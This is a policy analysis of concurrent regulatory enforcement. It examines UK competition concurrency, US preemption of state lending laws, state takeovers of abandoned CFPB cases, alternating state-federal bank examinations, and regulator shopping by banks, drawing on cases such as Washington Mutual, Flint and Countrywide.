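Regulators could also control a company more easily by enforcing or changing the conditions of its licence than by bringing a competition case, which might take years and end in an appeal. They told the auditors that such cases were slow, hard to prove and a heavy burden on their staff. *Concurrency* (Duke, 2014) explains that the Office of Fair Trading and the regulator also had to agree on which of them should take each case.

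Parliament reformed the system in 2013, and the changes took effect in April 2014. The new Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) replaced the Office of Fair Trading and gained the power to take cases from the regulators. The regulators now have to consider whether competition law would be more suitable before they use certain other powers. Macfarlanes' *A decade of enhanced concurrent competition enforcement* adds that the reform introduced duties to consult and a network for sharing expertise. The reform also allowed ministers to remove a regulator's competition powers.

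The table combines the audit office's figures with those in the CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024). "Commitments" are promises that a regulator accepts from a company instead of deciding whether it broke the law.

| Regulator | Infringement decisions, 2000–2010 | Infringement decisions, 2014–2024 | Commitments, 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
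| Ofgem (energy) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Office of Rail and Road | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ofwat (water) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | – | 1 | 0 |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | – | 2 | 0 |
| Payment Systems Regulator | – | 1 | 0 |

The CMA points out that the regulators made eight infringement decisions in the decade after the reform, up from two in the decade before. However, half of the eight came from the last three regulators in the table. Two of these gained competition powers only after the reform, and the Civil Aviation Authority gained its powers over airports in 2012. The other four regulators went from two decisions to four, which is too small a change to credit confidently to the reform. Northern Ireland's utility regulator brought no cases.

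The CMA has never used its power to take over a case from a regulator. Regulators can hand cases to the CMA, but this does not guarantee that anyone will finish them. In 2016 Ofgem gave the CMA an investigation into online search advertising because Ofgem's earlier contact with the companies might have led to accusations of impropriety. The CMA then closed the case as no longer a priority, according to Utility Week's *Too few competition probes*.

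Recent figures show no lasting rise in enforcement. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records that only two of the eight regulators used their competition enforcement powers in the year to March 2026. Even counting the CMA's own cases, there were no infringement decisions in the regulated industries that year, and there was one set of commitments. Over seven years, the CMA and the regulators together opened 24 investigations in these industries and made nine infringement decisions.

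A low number of cases does not necessarily mean that companies got away with violations, because regulators can also prevent abuse by setting rules in advance. In 2021 Ofcom decided that BT had too much power over the UK's telecoms infrastructure. It required BT's network company to let rivals use its ducts and poles and limited what it could charge them. Ofcom thought this would work faster than waiting for BT to abuse its position and then investigating. The CMA also argues that the number of cases is a poor measure of whether the system works.

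The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2024 that sharing powers with sector regulators probably produces more enforcement than it would achieve alone, partly because the regulators know their industries and take cases it would not prioritise. That is plausible, but the CMA was assessing a system it leads, and it had no similar system without shared powers for comparison.

### What keeps a shared power in use

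Competition cases are a main part of the job for most national authorities in the EU, while a British water regulator deals with pipes, pollution and household bills and can go for years without needing a competition lawyer. Critics told the CMA that regulators are also reluctant to damage good relations with the companies they supervise every day by pursuing a long legal fight.

The CMA describes a cycle in which a regulator with few cases loses its experts, which makes the next case slower and more expensive and gives the regulator another reason to avoid it. Even Ofgem, which has about 1,500 staff and uses its competition powers more than most regulators, struggles to recruit people with the right experience.

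A duty to consider using a power does not seem to break this cycle. In March 2026 the rail regulator found that Northern Trains had broken its licence by failing to train staff properly in disability awareness. Before acting, it had to consider whether competition law would be more suitable, and unsurprisingly decided it would not. Three other regulators also had to consider competition law at least once that year, and none opened a competition case as a result.

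Staff and a steady supply of leads seem to matter more. The FCA has a relatively large competition team, trains supervisors to recognise possible violations and looks for leads in data it already collects. In March 2026 it opened investigations into Mastercard, Visa and PayPal. The rail regulator has a small dedicated team, which has worked mainly on market studies. These examine how an industry works rather than whether a particular company has broken the law.

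Shared powers can also fall out of use when authorities free-ride by deferring to each other. In January 2026 the FCA and the payments regulator announced that they would not, for now, investigate a planned pricing model for a new type of bank payment. The CMA said it did not intend to take a different position, as its starting view was that the two regulators were better placed to decide. There was good reason to defer, because companies developing a useful service wanted certainty. But it also meant that a company with three possible enforcers faced, in practice, only one decision. In the Live Nation case, by contrast, the states refused to accept that the federal settlement had resolved the matter.

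The UK government's latest reforms could leave regulators with less power to act alone. At present a regulator can refer a whole market to the CMA for a detailed investigation. Ofcom did this with cloud computing in 2023, and the CMA's investigation found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Under proposals published in January 2026, regulators could only recommend a review, and the CMA could refuse. They could, however, take over monitoring remedies in their industries if the CMA agreed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government confirmed in May that it intended to legislate.

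A separate consultation in July proposed protecting companies that report cartels from claims for damages, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026). This might do more to increase the number of cases, since the industry regulators already get cases from the CMA's leniency programme and could get more if more companies confessed.

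## US consumer protection when one level of government withdraws or is shut out

In 2004 a federal bank regulator stopped states from applying their predatory-lending laws to national banks. In 2025 the federal consumer finance agency dropped many of its cases, leaving states to decide whether to bring them. Economists have measured how lenders behaved once the state laws no longer applied to them. The 2025 withdrawal is too recent for such studies, but the dropped cases give some idea of which work states can take over.

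### The bank regulator's two rules

American banks can choose between a federal and a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises federally chartered banks, known as national banks, which include most of the largest banks in the country.

From 1999, many states passed laws against predatory lending, which means making loans on abusive terms that borrowers often do not understand or cannot afford. The laws restricted balloon payments (large sums due at the end of a loan) and penalties for repaying a mortgage early, and some required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. A 1994 federal law had similar aims but applied only to loans with rates or fees so high that lenders rarely made them.

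The OCC's *Special Interest—On Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004) explains two rules the agency issued that January. One preempted, or displaced, state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" national banks' federal powers, including laws on loan terms and licensing. The other barred states from inspecting national banks or prosecuting them over their banking business, even under state laws that still applied. Both rules also covered the banks' operating subsidiaries, some of which specialised in subprime lending (to borrowers with weak credit records).

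The OCC argued that a patchwork of state laws raised costs and made credit scarcer. It proposed to protect national banks' customers itself while states concentrated on the lenders they supervised. John Hawke, who led the agency, thought this division would give consumers the most protection overall. He saw no evidence that national banks engaged in predatory lending "to any discernible degree", and he pointed out that almost all state attorneys general had expressed a similar view. The OCC also adopted two standards of its own, which banned consumer loans that relied mainly on what the bank could get by foreclosing, and unfair or deceptive lending practices.

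Hawke may well have been right about national banks' record up to 2003. But that record was a poor guide to how the banks would behave without state laws, because those laws had probably bound them until then.

### What happened to the mortgages

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to investors. Its baseline was national banks' loans in states without strong predatory-lending laws, where the OCC's rules changed little. It compared national banks' loans in the strong-law states with that baseline before and after February 2004. Because lending standards were falling everywhere, it made the same comparison for independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, and subtracted the general trend.

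The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing. Before preemption, a national bank's loan in a strong-law state had 35% lower odds of serious default than the baseline. Afterwards its odds were only 14% lower, a relative rise of about 32%. The odds for independent companies' loans rose by roughly 10%, which leaves a rise of about 20% to attribute to preemption. A 20% rise in the odds would increase a 12% chance of default to about 14%.

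The estimated effect on adjustable-rate refinancing was close to zero, and on home purchase loans, national banks did no worse than the independents. Ding and colleagues suggest that preemption made less difference to home purchases because state laws were stricter about refinancing. North Carolina's law covered only refinancing. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not account for the near-zero effect on adjustable-rate refinancing.

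In the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) found the most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost nothing. Both versions support the view that preemption increased default risk, but their strongest results are for different loan types, which makes any single percentage hard to trust. The 2010 report also left out loans that had been repaid or foreclosed on before December 2006. State attorneys general had an obvious interest in the answer, and a programme for them at Columbia Law School funded the report, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010).

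*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examined the terms of almost 7 million mortgages, about half of them from states with strong laws. It compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups alike. After preemption, the share of national banks' loans with a penalty for early repayment rose by about 15 percentage points relative to other lenders' loans. The average share was about 32%. These penalties lock borrowers into expensive loans they could otherwise refinance. The share of loans with penalty terms that would have broken state law rose by about 10 points.

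National banks also began lending to borrowers with weaker credit. In the simpler comparison, their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 41 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers. When the researchers added states without predatory-lending laws as a further control, the fall was only about 10 points. The effect on repayment penalties also shrank but remained substantial.

Di Maggio and colleagues then studied lenders still bound by state law despite preemption. In counties where national banks had a large market share, these lenders moved into risky products that state law still allowed, such as interest-only loans. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps this finding and also reports that these lenders used low introductory rates to attract borrowers.

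If preemption also made independent lenders' loans riskier, Ding and colleagues compared national banks with a group that preemption had affected too, so their estimate of its effect is probably too low. In that case, the OCC's proposed division of labour would also have been less clear-cut than it looked, because a federal decision about national banks would have changed what independent lenders sold, even though states kept full authority over those lenders.

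Preemption also gave lenders a reason to change regulators. Ding and colleagues note that JP Morgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters, and that national banks bought independent mortgage companies. In the strong-law states, lenders exempt from state law made 16% of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46% in 2007. (These figures include federally chartered savings institutions, which had been exempt since 1996.)

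### Losing the rules and losing the enforcers

The mortgage studies are better evidence about rules than about enforcement. Once the OCC had exempted national banks from a state's limit on prepayment penalties, a bank that exceeded the limit was no longer breaking the law, so there was no violation for any regulator to miss. The results support letting states set stricter standards than the federal government, as Ding and colleagues recommended, but they are weaker evidence on whether two authorities should enforce the same standard.

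A fairer test would need a state law that still applied to national banks but that states could not enforce. Fair-lending law, which bans discrimination against borrowers, was in this position from 2004 to 2009. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for unpublished lending data to find out whether they had discriminated. Public data had shown that black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to receive high-cost loans. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him. The OCC accepted that some state laws still applied to national banks but claimed that only it could enforce them.

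The case was named *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* because Andrew Cuomo had succeeded Spitzer. In June 2009 the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the OCC's ban on state lawsuits. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that under the OCC's rule, "The bark remains, but the bite does not."

The ruling left the ban on state inspections in place, a limit Scalia considered useful. A supervisor can examine a bank's books at any time and for any reason. A state that sues must first survive a motion to dismiss, and then a judge can stop it from searching the bank's files for an unknown offence. This protects banks when suspicions are unfounded, but it would have made Spitzer's inquiry harder, because he had a suspicious pattern and needed the banks' data to tell whether it was unlawful.

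### What Congress gave the states in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and narrowed the OCC's power to override state law. Under the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a state consumer finance law is preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, prevents or significantly interferes with the use of their powers, or conflicts with certain other federal laws. The OCC must assess interference case by case, on substantial evidence. National banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption from state law unless they were national banks themselves. Congress also wrote the *Cuomo* ruling into the statute.

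Another section of the U.S. Code gives state attorneys general concurrent jurisdiction to enforce Dodd-Frank's consumer provisions, which include a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Before suing, a state must normally send the Bureau its complaint and say whether the two need to coordinate. In an emergency, the state can sue first and notify the Bureau immediately afterwards. The Bureau can join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the outcome, but it cannot veto the suit.

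National banks are again an exception, because a state attorney general can enforce the Bureau's regulations against them but not the general provisions of the Act. The states' power over the largest banks therefore depends partly on whether the Bureau is willing to write regulations and keep them. States can still use their own consumer laws, and some older federal statutes may also help. In January 2024, New York sued Citibank under the federal law on electronic payments, one of several examples in America's Credit Unions' *The Big Fifty*.

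There is also a federal backup for large banks. The Bureau supervises only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, according to LexBlog's *OCC Reaffirms That Its National Bank Preemption Regulations Are Lawful* (2025). If one of these banks breaks consumer finance law, its main regulator can recommend that the Bureau act, and can bring the case itself if the Bureau has not done so within 120 days. This resembles the deposit insurer's backup power, but the same president chooses the leaders of both the Bureau and the main regulator. The FTC cannot serve as another backup because its statute largely exempts banks.

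### The Bureau withdraws

According to America's Credit Unions, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a report and guidance on how states could enforce consumer finance law on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of president. The Bureau sued Capital One the same day. In February, a new acting director told the Bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and by mid-year the Bureau had dropped more than twenty enforcement cases.

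The Capital One case concerned two nearly identical savings accounts. The Bureau alleged that the bank had kept the rate on its older account at 0.3% while paying more than 4% on the new one, and had avoided telling existing customers about the difference. It estimated that customers had lost more than $2 billion in interest. The Bureau dropped the case on 27 February, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued over the same conduct in May.

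Capital One's customers had also brought a class action, which the bank agreed to settle for $425 million. New York and 17 other states objected that the amount was far too low and that customers would keep earning the low rate. A federal judge rejected the settlement in November 2025. In a revised agreement in January 2026, the bank kept the $425 million and also committed to paying holders of the old account the higher rate. The states had improved a private settlement as well as bringing their own suit, although $425 million was about a fifth of the loss the Bureau had alleged.

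The Bureau's other well-known case was about Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts. In December 2024 it sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, along with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that poor safeguards against fraud had cost the three banks' customers more than $870 million over seven years. The Bureau dropped the case in March 2025. New York sued in August, alleging more than $1 billion in losses, but named only the operator. The suit could force Zelle to improve its safeguards, but it does not directly test whether the three banks wrongly refused to refund their customers.

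The Bureau ended both cases in a way that prevents it from filing the same claims again, even under a later director. Any recovery therefore now depends on other plaintiffs.

New York also continued alone with two suits it had brought jointly with the Bureau, against the car lender Credit Acceptance and the money-transfer company MoneyGram. That makes at least four abandoned federal cases that a state has pursued, all through the New York attorney general's office. In the two joint suits, New York had the same advantage as the states in the Live Nation trial, because it was already a plaintiff when the federal government withdrew.

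No state appears to have taken over two other cases that the Bureau dropped in February 2025. The Bureau had accused Vanderbilt Mortgage of lending to buyers of manufactured homes who plainly could not afford the repayments, and Heights Finance of pushing struggling borrowers to refinance their loans repeatedly. States may have had good reasons not to step in, such as doubts about the evidence, but the customers in these cases were poorer than the typical holder of a Capital One savings account and less able to sue for themselves.

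States have even less chance of rescuing a case that the Bureau has already won. In November 2024 Navy Federal, a credit union that serves military families, agreed to refund $80 million in overdraft fees. The Bureau cancelled the order in July 2025, before the refunds were due. A state that was not a party to the order cannot enforce it and would have to prove the violations itself.

### Wells Fargo's fake accounts

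Wells Fargo set aggressive sales targets for its branch staff, and thousands of them met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. A federal supervisor had offices at the bank and full access to its records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | OCC examiners know of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales incentives |
| December 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* reports that staff have opened accounts without customers' permission |
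| May 2015 | The Los Angeles city attorney sues the bank in a California court |
| June 2015 | The OCC tells the bank to correct its sales practices and assess the harm to customers |
| September 2016 | The bank agrees to pay $185 million: $100 million to the Bureau, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles |
| April 2017 | The OCC publishes a review of its own supervision |
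| December 2018 | The bank settles with all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for $575 million |

The OCC's review found that examiners had raised the 700 complaints with the head of the bank's retail business in 2010, but it found no record that they had investigated the cause or made sure the bank did. It concluded that the agency's supervision of the problem was untimely and ineffective. The regulator had both the information and the legal power to act for more than five years before the city sued.

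Los Angeles had much less authority and information. It could not inspect the bank, and it learned of the problem from a newspaper, whose reporter had heard about it from employees and customers. The city was not solely responsible for the outcome, because the OCC had begun pressing the bank about its sales practices shortly before the lawsuit. But the suit brought the allegations to court, so the bank and its supervisor could no longer deal with them in private.

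The federal agencies were still needed to find out how large the problem was. A consultant reviewed the bank's nationwide records and counted about two million accounts that staff might have opened without permission, a figure the bank later raised to 3.5 million. A city suing under California law would have struggled to get a national count, and customers in Ohio or Texas would have had no claim to any penalties it won.

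### What a state can take over

The Bureau's complaint against Capital One publicly described what the bank had done, and anyone could check the bank's advertised interest rates, so New York could build a case without inspecting anything. Lawsuits over conduct that is already public are the part of the Bureau's work that states can replace most easily, if they have the lawyers and want to act. Some states have also strengthened their own laws. In December 2025, New York extended its main consumer law, which already covered deceptive practices, to unfair and abusive ones.

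State suits still leave gaps. An attorney general normally recovers money only for the state's own residents, so a borrower's protection depends on where they live. States can act together, as they did against Wells Fargo, but that settlement came more than two years after the federal one. If attorneys general who agree with a federal withdrawal also decline to sue, their residents have neither enforcer.

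Routine inspection is much harder to replace. In April 2025 the Bureau told its staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more of the work to states. States can examine many of the lenders they license, such as payday lenders and independent mortgage companies. They can't examine national banks, because the OCC kept its exclusive power to inspect them after both *Cuomo* and Dodd-Frank. The Bureau's cuts therefore leave the largest banks with fewer inspections for consumer violations, and states can't legally make up the difference.

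The loss will be hard to see, because violations that examiners would have found do not appear on any list of dropped cases. Inspection can fail, as it did at Wells Fargo, where the OCC had access and did little with it. But outsiders heard about the fake accounts there because thousands of employees knew about them and customers could spot them on their statements. An error in mortgage payment software might involve only a few engineers and cost each customer a few dollars a month, so a state could sue over it but might not hear about it.

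As the Bureau leaves more consumer protection to the states, other federal policies can make that work harder. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew its broad 2022 interpretation of the states' power to enforce federal consumer law. The following month, LexBlog reports, the OCC reaffirmed that its rules preempting state law were lawful.

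## State and federal supervisors sharing one task

Economists' best measurements of what happens when two authorities share a job come from bank examination, a task that states would struggle to take over from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Regulators are usually hard to compare because they oversee different companies. American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing a charter, so a regulator with few problem banks may be lenient or may have attracted sound banks. State-chartered banks allow a fairer comparison because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank.

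### Taking turns at the same bank

The rotation became national policy after the Riegle Act of 1994, which aimed to spare banks two examinations in the same year. State and federal examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the FDIC. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and count against it when it wants to merge or open branches.

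*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks, using about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. The examination schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so there is no reason for banks to be systematically weaker when the federal examiners arrive. A consistent gap in the ratings therefore reflects a difference in the examiners rather than in the banks.

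Federal ratings were 0.095 points worse, compared with an average rating of 1.70. That sounds tiny, but a bank's rating seldom changes, and the gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a typical bank's ratings over time. The number of changes shows the difference more clearly:

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
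| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| Upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners downgraded banks 1.6 times as often as state examiners did, and made serious downgrades 2.2 times as often. The average bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment.

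In response to the stricter federal examinations, the banks recorded slightly more bad loans, held slightly more capital and reported lower profits, but their lending did not slow. Some began adjusting their books about six months before federal examiners were due, which probably makes the measured gap between federal and state examinations smaller than the real one.

### Whether leniency was costly

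State examiners were more lenient, relative to federal ones, in states where more banks failed. A failure rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gap about 40% wider. This is only a correlation, and it disappears when the analysis also includes three other signs of trouble in the state's banks.

The evidence on individual banks is a little better. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had been much harsher on it than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation wider raised that likelihood by 40%. But a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so this partly shows that earlier ratings predict later ones.

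Local unemployment had the largest effect on state leniency. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. State examiners may have been trying to protect local jobs and lending when banks most needed scrutiny. States with more experienced examiners were somewhat stricter, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were, if anything, stricter.

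### From two examinations to one

Before the rotation began, state and federal regulators supervised banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues followed state-chartered banks for two years before and after the change, and compared them with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had changed little. The state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to the others. They also had fewer bad loans and lower expenses.

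When both supervisors examine a bank together, the bank has to satisfy the stricter one. When they alternate, the stricter one leads the examination only half the time. If that alone explained the change, ratings should have improved by about half the federal-state gap, or roughly 0.05 points. They improved by more, which may be because banks also lost a second examination, but the study can't fully separate the two effects. Some banks may also have deserved their better ratings.

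Rotation saved banks and supervisors money, as intended, but it leads to delay as well as leniency. If a bank starts making reckless loans just after a federal examination, the next scheduled federal examination is two years away, or three at a smaller bank.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), the state regulators' professional association, replied that an earlier draft of the study reflected a misunderstanding of how examinations work. State and federal supervisors talk regularly whichever of them is leading, particularly when a downgrade is likely. Many examinations are joint. In these, the "lead agency" manages the process and completes the report, but both teams decide the rating. If they can't agree, each can issue its own rating, though this is rare.

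Many ratings do reflect more than one agency's view, as the reply says, but that would normally make the gap smaller. If the two agencies settled every rating together, the ratings should not depend on whose turn it was. Agarwal and colleagues also report that their results hold when they exclude the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

CSBS was more convincing when it rejected the idea that the harsher rating must be correct. State examiners may understand local conditions better, and they can often get a problem fixed without a downgrade. Some of the upgrades that look lenient may have corrected federal false alarms. The ratings alone can't show whether they did, although the steady lending suggests that any false alarms did little harm to borrowers.

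CSBS also objected to the draft's conclusion that banks had captured their state supervisors. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation.

### When states replaced the federal regulator

Investment advisers recommend shares, bonds and funds to clients, and the law requires them to put their clients' interests first. Until 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversaw firms managing $25 million to $100 million. The Dodd-Frank Act then moved oversight of these mid-sized firms to state regulators so that the SEC could concentrate on hedge funds and other private funds. The rules for advisers stayed the same.

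*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compares 2,089 firms that moved to state oversight with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. In an average year from 2009 to 2014, 1.07% of individual advisers received at least one customer complaint. Complaints in the whole sample were falling after the financial crisis, but after the transfer the rate at the firms that moved rose relative to the others by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 30–40% of the average.

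Complaints increased most in states where regulators had few staff for each firm and their budgets had not grown, and largely did not increase in the quarter of states with the fastest-growing budgets. This suggests the increase was not a good sign that state regulators were uncovering more misconduct, because then it should have been largest in states with strong regulators. The increase was also concentrated among advisers who worked more than 50 miles from the state regulator or had received complaints before. Firms with mostly less wealthy clients accounted for nearly all of it.

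This pattern is strong evidence that weaker oversight led to worse service. The size of the effect is less certain because the transfer also reduced the SEC's workload, so part of the gap may reflect better supervision of the firms that stayed.

The study measures how well one regulator does another's job and provides little evidence about overlap. Mid-sized firms had the SEC as their adviser regulator before the transfer and a state regulator afterwards, and nobody tested what would have happened with both. Still, the result suggests that relying on thinly staffed states is risky when a federal agency withdraws.

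### Washington Mutual's two federal regulators

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008 after years of risky mortgage lending. It was the largest bank failure in American history at the time. Agarwal and colleagues use it to introduce their study. That choice annoyed the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) because both regulators involved were federal.

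The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions until 2011, was the main regulator. The FDIC insured the deposits and had backup powers. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the thrift office repeatedly found weak lending standards but did not make the bank correct them in time. An FDIC examiner assigned full-time to the bank prepared separate assessments of its risk to the insurance fund:

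| Date | FDIC's risk grade (A best, E worst) | Thrift office's rating (1 best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

The FDIC, the second regulator, noticed the growing danger but had trouble investigating it. An agreement between the federal banking agencies required the FDIC to show that a bank posed a high risk before sending in extra examiners, but the FDIC needed those examiners to assess the risk. In 2006 the thrift office refused an FDIC request, then reversed the decision about two months later. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but barred them from reading the home loan files, although their main concern was poor lending standards. CSBS adds that the thrift office had helped shape the FDIC board policy that limited these backup powers.

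A Senate staff report, described in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, likewise found that the thrift office had blocked the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank. But the FDIC also did not challenge the official rating until 2008, because until then it thought the rating was appropriate. The risky loans were still performing, and neither regulator treated future losses as a reason for a downgrade.

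The FDIC wanted a rating of 4 but still didn't use its own enforcement powers, because the required procedure was too cumbersome. The thrift office agreed to that rating seven days before the bank failed.

The official rating also determined what the bank paid for deposit insurance. The FDIC charged it nothing from 2003 to 2006. The FDIC's own risk grade for the bank was worsening, but the agency could not use that grade even to set its own premiums. The insurance fund escaped a loss only because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank.

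### Flint's water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The city did not treat the water to prevent corrosion, so lead from pipes and fittings could leach into the supply of nearly 100,000 people. Michigan's environmental department was responsible for enforcing the federal drinking water rules. The EPA kept the power to demand information, take its own enforcement action and remove the state from that role.

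The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) found that Michigan's environmental department had advised the city to run more tests and delay corrosion treatment. Residents began reporting concerns about lead to the EPA's regional office in February 2015. The state department took no formal enforcement action over the missing treatment until that August. The EPA issued an emergency order in January 2016, 21 months after the city switched its water source.

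WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis* (2018) reports that the EPA issued its Flint order seven months after it had enough information and authority to do so. Miguel Del Toral, an EPA scientist, had repeatedly warned the regional director about the lead. Grist's *The EPA failed Flint. Now we know exactly how* reports that officials almost always deferred to the state, and that one home's water tested at 13,000 parts per billion. The federal threshold for action is 15, though it applies to samples from a whole water system rather than one home.

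Unlike the FDIC, the EPA could act without the first regulator's permission. The inspector general blamed unclear responsibilities, poor communication and the lack of a proper system for judging risk. Wilson (2018) reports in *Management weakness delayed U.S. EPA Flint response* that the regional office's emphasis on collaboration also kept it from overseeing the state department effectively. This looks more like deference than free-riding, but the result was similar.

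### When sharing adds a check

A second supervisor is a real check when it works alongside the first, can inspect for itself and can act on what it finds. Sharing weakens the stricter supervisor when the more lenient one takes over some of its work, as happens when they alternate examinations, and can also weaken it by making it ask for access or agreement. Simultaneous examinations are probably worth the extra cost for a dangerous company. For thousands of small, healthy banks, alternating may be a sensible way to save money, provided that the stricter examiner can return quickly when something goes wrong.

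The bank rotation has such a safeguard, because a bank whose rating falls to 3 or worse leaves the normal schedule. But a lenient examiner can keep a weak bank on the schedule by rating it 2. The FDIC faced the same difficulty at Washington Mutual, where its access depended partly on the thrift office's rating.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" that let a more distant regulator intervene, especially at large banks and in hard times. These will work best if they depend on facts the first regulator doesn't control, such as a bank's size or the local unemployment rate. For drinking water, the trigger could be a cluster of high lead readings. In Flint, the EPA already had permission to intervene and that wasn't enough, so the trigger should probably also require the second regulator to act by a deadline or publish its reasons for waiting.

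## Forum shopping, conflicting rulings and double punishment

Between 2003 and 2008, Washington Mutual paid its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, at least $30 million a year in fees. The Regulatory Review puts this at 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, and the agency would have lost that money if the bank had changed its charter. A regulator in that position has a reason to be lenient even if the bank never threatens to leave.

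Forum shopping means choosing the regulator or court expected to be most favourable. A company can do this when its location or licence determines who regulates it. When several authorities may act, the company has less choice, but complainants can choose where to complain and enforcers where to sue.

### Banks that changed regulator

Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, had two federal regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. On 12 March 2007 the bank exchanged its national charter for a savings bank charter, which put both companies under the Office of Thrift Supervision alone.

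Countrywide said it was switching to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) because it wanted a single regulator focused on housing. In American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), outsiders suggested two other reasons: the OTS was "a little more relaxed" about unconventional mortgages, in one executive's words, and it had a stronger legal claim to override state law.

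The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, found internal documents that support the outsiders' view. A Countrywide briefing paper described the thrift office as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. Countrywide's chief executive wrote that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by "pay option" loans, which let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, while the thrift office was not. The thrift office had also been promoting itself to Countrywide. It needed the business, because Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets out of its thrift charters.

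These documents are good evidence that Countrywide shopped for a lenient regulator, but they don't show that the switch caused its collapse. By March 2007 Countrywide had made most of its riskiest loans, under the two regulators it was leaving.

Two economists have studied bank switching more broadly and reached different conclusions. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, involving almost 11% of banks. Profitability generally rose or stayed the same at banks that switched, and their risk of failure did not rise overall. Rosen saw this as a sign of healthy competition between regulators, since a bank might leave a regulator too timid to approve a useful new product.

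Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, tested whether switching charters improved a bank's rating. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because regulators are supposed to accept only sound banks. Rezende therefore used the gap between national and state regulators' fees. These fees depend largely on a bank's size, so the gap gives a bank a reason to switch that is unrelated to its health.

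For a typical national bank, moving to a state charter reduced the chance of a poor rating (3 or worse) from 12% to almost zero. For a typical state bank moving to a national charter, the chance fell from 14% to almost zero. Improvement in both directions suggests that regulators went easy on newcomers, because if one side had simply been more lenient, ratings should have improved only for banks moving to that side. The near-zero figures depend heavily on the statistical model, though. In a simpler model, the chance fell from 12% to 5% for national banks and from 13% to 4% for state banks.

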